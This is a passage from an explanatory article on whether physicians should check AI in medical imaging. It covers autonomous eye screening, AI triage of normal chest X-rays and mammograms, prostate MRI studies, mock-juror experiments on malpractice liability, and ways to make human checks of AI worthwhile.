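Physicians and AI also make different mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' finished reports and found discrepancies in 5,289. Radiologists confirmed that 35 of these were clinically relevant findings missing from the report, most of them lung nodules. The software caught some real errors, but it raised about 150 discrepancies for each one. If it had written the reports itself, nobody would have separated the real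 findings from the rest before the reports reached the treating physician.

The right care after a scan depends partly on the patient's wishes. One patient with a small, slow-growing tumour may choose surgery, while another, who is 88 and frail, may prefer to leave it alone. The treating physician can discuss these choices even if software has read the scan, so patients' wishes are a better reason to keep a physician in charge of care than to have one read every image. But patients also have views about who reads the image. *Autonomous reporting* cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

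A physician who signs a report can also answer for it. The patient can ask the radiologist what went wrong, complain to a regulator or sue. According to the same article, no established framework exists for errors that AI makes on its own. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital.

### When a check adds little

A physician who can overrule the AI may be wrong to do so. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was already better than people.

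Even when a physician's check does no harm, it may be a poor use of time. In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists read the mammograms of 260,739 women with AI support, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers in that group, or at most about one in 6,500. At 25 seconds per mammogram, the median for unmarked cases in the NHS experiment, a radiologist would need at least 45 hours to find one of these cancers. Reading the mammograms of all 260,739 women at the same speed would turn up about one cancer an hour.

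The mammograms tagged as normal probably contained more than 20 cancers, because some radiologists hurried through them. A slower check might find more.

*Autonomous reporting* puts the British shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. If one of those X-rays shows a cancer, requiring a human to read it delays the diagnosis.

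### Dividing the work

In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, proposed that AI and radiologists mostly stop judging the same images together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial. Rajpurkar's reason is that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He told Radiology Today that they therefore rely on AI both too much and too little. If AI and radiologists did separate parts of the work, radiologists would not have to weigh the AI's opinion against their own.

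The editorial describes three ways to do this:

- AI goes first, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between having AI go first and having the physician go first. In one example, a trauma centre lets AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but has the physician go first when teaching residents.

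Physicians can still over-rely on AI when they divide tasks with it. A radiologist who works from an AI summary, for example, may never learn that it left out an earlier cancer. Dividing cases eliminates over-reliance in those that AI decides alone, but only because nobody is left to catch its errors. This is worthwhile if the software can identify which cases it will get right.

A simulation with 400 prostate MRI examinations suggests that AI can sometimes decide a case without a physician. Twilt and Saha (2026) report that AI decided 195 of the cases, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7% each. Across all 400, dividing the cases between AI and physicians raised specificity from 57.7% to 69.2%, while sensitivity stayed about the same, at 89.0%.

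A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave once the easy cases were gone. *Autonomous reporting* warns that the remaining cases would be harder and more tiring, and that radiologists need regular practice with normal images to stay confident when they call one normal. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programmes before adopting any of these arrangements.

### Eye screening in American clinics

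Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that works without a clinician interpreting the images.

Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images. The software gives one of two results: see an eye specialist or repeat the screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology [AAO], 2018). If the photographs are too poor, it prompts staff to retake them. The FDA permits its use only in people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

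Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. A specialist centre judged the same patients from wider, better images. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Another 40 patients had no complete result from the specialist centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

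Many of these patients would otherwise have no test, so a test that nobody checks can help them even if its 87% sensitivity looks low. Even a perfect examination finds only about half of the disease if half of patients skip it. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

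The software does not replace a full eye examination. In the pivotal trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. Patients who hear that their eyes need no attention for a year may not know that the software was not designed to look for glaucoma.

Three such systems now have FDA clearance, but few patients are screened with them. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Good results for one product are also weak evidence that another will work well. Retinal Physician reports that when researchers ran seven algorithms on the same images from American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

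### Normal X-rays and mammograms in Europe

ChestLink analyses chest X-rays of adults. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that ChestLink automatically signs off X-rays with no abnormal findings and sends the rest to a radiologist. ChestLink has had a CE mark, the certification needed for sale in the EU, for this use since 2022. Sectra bought its maker in April 2026. British hospitals can't let it sign off X-rays automatically, because British radiation rules require a human to sign the report.

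Developers set such tools to be very cautious. *Autonomous reporting* cites studies in which sensitivity exceeded 99% but specificity fell to between 28% and 67%. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays, which would reduce radiologists' chest X-ray reporting by 15%.

In that study, only 29% of the X-rays were normal. Suppose a tool with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity reads 1,000 such X-rays. It clears 145 of the 290 normal ones and 7 of the 710 abnormal ones. About 1 in 20 of the X-rays it clears is therefore abnormal, even though it misses only 1% of the abnormal ones. Missing an old healed fracture would do no harm, but missing an early tumour could. Experts have not agreed on what counts as a "normal" X-ray, so error rates for different products may not be comparable.

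Breast screening is different because almost everyone screened is healthy. In September 2026 Vara received the first CE mark for software that reports mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The mark covers only organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist must read every mammogram that the software does not clear.

The Next Web points out that radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, the main study behind the certification, so the study did not test the software clearing mammograms alone. As a rough estimate from PRAIM's results, if the software had cleared the mammograms it tagged as normal, screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in them, a little over 1% of all the cancers found in the AI group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a similar calculation from Norway,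 in which AI would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

Vara says its monitoring system tracks each site's scanners, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits. The company does not expect screening programmes to switch immediately, and national guidelines would have to allow it.

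### AI alone against physicians in 2026

*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes SCARLET-1, an international study of the model that *CONTEXT-PCa* will extend. Researchers trained the model on more than 18,000 MRI examinations and tested it on three other groups of men. Given one randomly chosen man with significant cancer and one without, the model would score the man with cancer higher 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that the model performed about as well as radiologists in routine care.

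The model's effect on biopsies varied much more. In one screening group, it found 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In another, it found about as many significant cancers with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. A hospital can't tell from the average which result to expect.

The study also used past scans, so it cannot always show whether the model was right. Only a biopsy shows reliably whether a man has cancer, and the decision to do a biopsy usually depended partly on what a radiologist saw. If the model flags cancer in a man who never had a biopsy, the result may be a false alarm or a cancer that the radiologist missed.

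MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reported that the PARADIGM trial launched in June. Men in the trial will have a biopsy if either the AI or the radiologist finds something suspicious, according to EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection*. The biopsy results will show which was right in most cases where the two disagree, but not how many cancers both miss.

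The most prominent comparison of language models with physicians is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in 2026. DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which newer models have since surpassed. In five of them, which used published vignettes and earlier studies, o1 did better than the physicians. The sixth used the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital at three points, from arrival to admission. The model did well at the start, when there was least information, and physicians caught up as more came in.

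This is strong evidence that a language model can reason from a written case at least as well as many physicians. But even an unedited emergency record contains only what staff thought to ask, examine and write down, and a physician working from it can't ask the patient another question. The comparison also measured answers, not patient outcomes.

Comparisons on selected cases can also leave out practical failures. At the Dublin hospital described earlier, the clot-detection software left a fifth of the eligible scans unanalysed. A study that includes only cases with an AI answer would not count those scans.

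Peter Brodeur told DHI that his team is "in no way" claiming that AI is ready to replace physicians, and wants trials of physicians using these models with real patients. Such trials should include a group in which AI works alone, at least for low-risk decisions. Without that group, they will show whether AI helps physicians, but not whether patients benefit from having a physician check the AI's work.

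### What happens in court

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A physician breaches the duty by failing to act as a competent physician would have in the circumstances. Following the AI is therefore not a complete defence, and rejecting it is not automatically negligent. American juries usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

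Responsibility still falls mainly on the physician. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and manufacturers' instructions typically make the user responsible for every decision. The American College of Radiology also expects users to assess the AI's output themselves, in a practice parameter that is not a legal standard. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

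Too few real cases exist to show how courts will apply these rules, so researchers have used mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of two invented cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants read different versions of what the AI had found.

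| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| It found no bleed either | 50% |
| It found no bleed either, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Disagreeing with the AI made the radiologist look much worse to participants, but agreeing with it gave little protection unless participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is always right.

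In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. That share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag, even though the extra reading had not helped the patient.

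Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied a treatment decision. A physician chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, either following the AI's advice or going against it, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same choice.

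| Dose given | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among American adults, the AI's support raised a physician's rating by about 0.4 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.3 points. German physicians, from whom German courts draw their experts, judged a colleague especially harshly for giving a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. But every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so participants generally found even that choice defensible.

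These experiments did not involve real trials or deliberation among jurors. But if real courts behave similarly, physicians have a reason to agree with AI even when they think it is wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a hundred false flags gets no credit in court, because none of those patients has a reason to sue. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, told Penn State that physicians risk too much by disagreeing with AI and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

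### Blame without control

Some critics argue that a human check can protect the manufacturer and the hospital more than the patient. The hospital chooses the tool and decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. The manufacturer knows how the tool fails. The radiologist signs the report and takes the blame, but may not have enough time to search the scan or any information about why the AI classified it as normal. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

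One reply is that even a weak check catches some errors. Despite the AI's misleading help, the median NHS reader still detected 39% of the cancers it had missed. Another is that the law already takes working conditions into account, because the standard is what a competent physician would have done with the knowledge and resources available. A physician who faced no liability might also check less carefully.

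These are good reasons to keep a check that works, but they don't justify putting all the responsibility on the person who performs it. Holding a radiologist liable for an error can't prevent it if the hospital allows ten seconds per scan. The juror experiments also suggest that the public may show little leniency toward a radiologist who overruled an AI that turned out to be right.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for the software's results, an arrangement the paper describes as exceptional. This gives the maker a financial reason to reduce errors and to keep clinics from using the product on unsuitable patients. Holding the maker liable is easier when the software decides alone, because if a physician also reads the image, the company can argue that the physician should have caught the mistake.

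### Making the check worthwhile

A physician's check adds most when it uses information the AI did not have, such as an earlier scan, a conversation with the patient or a reading made before the AI's answer appeared. A physician who only looks at the spot the AI highlighted and agrees adds very little.

The check also takes time, which the hospital has to include in the workload. If there isn't enough time for every case, it is better to check half of them properly than all of them in a hurry, provided the other half are cases where the AI is known to be reliable.

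The physician also needs real authority to disagree. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to give that authority to the people who oversee high-risk systems, but this may not be enough if radiologists fear being sued each time they reject an AI flag. Hospitals could record the reason for each rejection. They could also keep the tool's local error rates on file, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

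Finally, physicians have to find out how their decisions turned out, and hospitals have to check the cases that AI decides alone. In an English evaluation of AI for eye screening, human graders reviewed a random 10% of the images that the software had cleared. This works less well when disease is very rare. If Vara's software cleared 130,000 mammograms and radiologists reviewed 10% of them, they would find about two cancers at the rate seen in PRAIM. If the software began to miss twice as many, they would find about four, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The screening programme would therefore also have to count the cancers diagnosed over the next two years among women whose mammograms no radiologist had read.
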